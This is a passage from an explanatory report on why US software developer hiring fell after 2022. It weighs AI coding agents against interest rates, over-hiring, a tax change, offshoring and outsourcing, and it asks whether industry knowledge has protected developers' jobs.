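Several other changes began around the time ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to invest in new software. Technology companies also had too many staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

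A change in US tax law also took effect in 2022. Until then, a company could deduct the full cost of developing software from its income in the year it spent the money. Afterwards, it had to spread the deduction over at least five years and could deduct only a tenth in the first. For example, a small software company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers' pay would previously have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it owed tax on $900,000 it had already spent.

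Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether such causes could explain the gap among young workers. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups stayed at about 18 points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on software. They also argue against the tax and technology-slump explanations, because the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

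That last test shows that the tax rule cannot explain why young people are losing ground in other office jobs. But because it leaves out developers, it does not show how much the rule, or over-hiring, reduced the number of developers.

The trend in developer job listings suggests that these other causes mattered a great deal. Over-hiring and high interest rates can explain a steep fall after 2022 more easily than the AI tools of the time can. Congress restored the immediate deduction for software developed in the United States in July 2025, two months after listings reached their low, so the tax change may have helped the recovery too. But none of these causes explains why listings for senior roles recovered so much more than others. AI could explain it, if companies use agents for work they used to give beginners. Caution could also explain it, because an employer that can afford only one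 new developer may prefer an experienced one.

### Freelancers, contractors and offshoring

Contractors and freelancers who build from other people's specifications are the most exposed to AI, but figures on them are especially hard to interpret.

Suppose the equipment rental firm used to pay a freelancer $4,000 for a new booking screen, but posts no such job this year. The senior clerk may have built the screen with an agent, in which case AI has taken the freelancer's work. Or the firm may have hired an employee, or may not need another screen. In each case, the number of jobs posted on a platform would fall by one. If the firm still posted the job but paid only $1,000, the number would not fall, although the freelancer would be much worse off.

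Staff numbers at Indian outsourcing companies are similarly hard to interpret. If a US insurer moves the maintenance of its claims system to an Indian contractor, the contractor may hire 50 people while the insurer stops replacing its own developers. If AI agents then do half of the maintenance, the contractor needs only 25 people, so its staff numbers fall even though the American jobs have not come back. The contractor might also lose the work for a reason unrelated to AI, such as the insurer opening its own office in India. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much work the contractor did and for whom, as well as how many people it employed.

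Offshoring could also explain part of the decline in US hiring of young people, because work that can be done remotely is easier to send abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell behind even in occupations where remote work is impractical, so offshoring cannot be the whole explanation. But it may matter more for developers, because programming is one of the easiest jobs to do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report a conflicting study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and fewer junior hires.

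### Whether business knowledge has protected anyone

None of this evidence separates developers who know an industry well from those who know only how to program, so it cannot show whether business knowledge has protected anyone's job. A few findings are related to this question, but each measures something else.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, with occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Employment of young workers grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, while employment of experienced workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. The second result held after they adjusted for education. That result is encouraging for senior clerks, and perhaps for developers who have spent ten years working on the same payroll system.

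But the comparison is between whole occupations, so all software developers get the same score for tacit knowledge, whether or not they understand payroll. The measure includes required work experience, on-the-job training, and activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts.

Raymond and Dillon compared different kinds of technical work. They had a language model read a million job descriptions from LinkedIn and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing and documenting code. After firms adopted Copilot, they hired fewer people for the jobs with the most coding, especially at junior level. Hiring for systems and infrastructure work, such as running servers and networks, did not detectably change. This supports the idea that developers are safer if coding is a smaller part of their job. But people who run servers have a different kind of technical knowledge, and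 don't necessarily know more than programmers about business rules such as those for late charges.

The study that found more hiring at firms with Copilot is the only one to mention industry knowledge directly. Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview about the study, reports that newly hired engineers had about 5% to 13% more non-programming skills than before, with no loss of coding skills. These skills include domain expertise, but also communication, collaboration and project management. The increase could therefore come from employers wanting developers to talk to clients more, rather than wanting them to understand an industry such as insurance.

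Pay data are also inconclusive. Software developers earn much more than computer programmers, but their jobs also involve more design and responsibility. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had changed little with exposure to AI, though for a time it grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers. That may only be because companies had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise.

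The growth in senior listings fits the argument about business knowledge, but senior developers also know more about databases, security and how large programs fail. A proper test would compare developers who had stayed in one industry with developers who had equally long careers across several, and see which group kept more of their jobs after their employers adopted agents.
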